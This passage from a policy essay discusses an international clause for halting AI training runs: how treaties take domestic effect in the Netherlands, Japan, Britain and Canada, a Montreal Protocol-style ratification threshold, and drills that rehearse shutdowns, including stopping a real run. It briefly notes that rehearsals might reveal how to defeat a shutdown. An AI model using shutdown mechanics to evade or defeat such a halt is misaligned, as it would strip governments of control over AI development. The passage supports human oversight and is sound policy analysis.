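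Allied constitutions differ in how treaties take effect in domestic law. Dutch courts can directly apply a treaty provision that is written to bind everyone, even over a conflicting statute, but the model clause addresses only governments. In Japan a treaty becomes part of domestic law, though penalties for disobeying an order would still need a statute. Britain and Canada generally need legislation to put a treaty into effect, and under a 1937 ruling, Canada's federal parliament gains no power over provincial matters merely because Canada has signed a treaty.

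The clause therefore requires each country to pass its own halt law, so that a Dutch official orders a Dutch operator to stop and a Dutch judge can review the decision. This requirement also answers much of the objection in The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), which warns that an international regime could import foreign restrictions on speech. A Dutch order against a site in Virginia would take effect through an American statute, and American judges could strike down the statute or block its use if either violated the First Amendment.

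Parliaments may be slow to pass these laws, or never pass them. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals it controlled before it took effect. Allies could adopt a similar threshold based on computing capacity, so that no country would have to bind itself before the other main hosts did.

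### Drills

Rehearsals would cost money and might show outsiders how to defeat a shutdown. But officials could practise most of the steps, including confirming an order, finding the operator and preparing the legal papers, without switching anything off. Nuclear regulators already hold cross-border exercises. In June 2025 more than 75 countries took part in a 36-hour exercise run by the International Atomic Energy Agency, based on a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant.

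An ally should also occasionally stop a real training run, if the developer agrees and has just saved the model. Large runs already recover from frequent interruptions, as Meta's Llama 3 training did. The run would lose a few hours of computing, and the planned stop would test whether the phone numbers, passwords and power switches worked.
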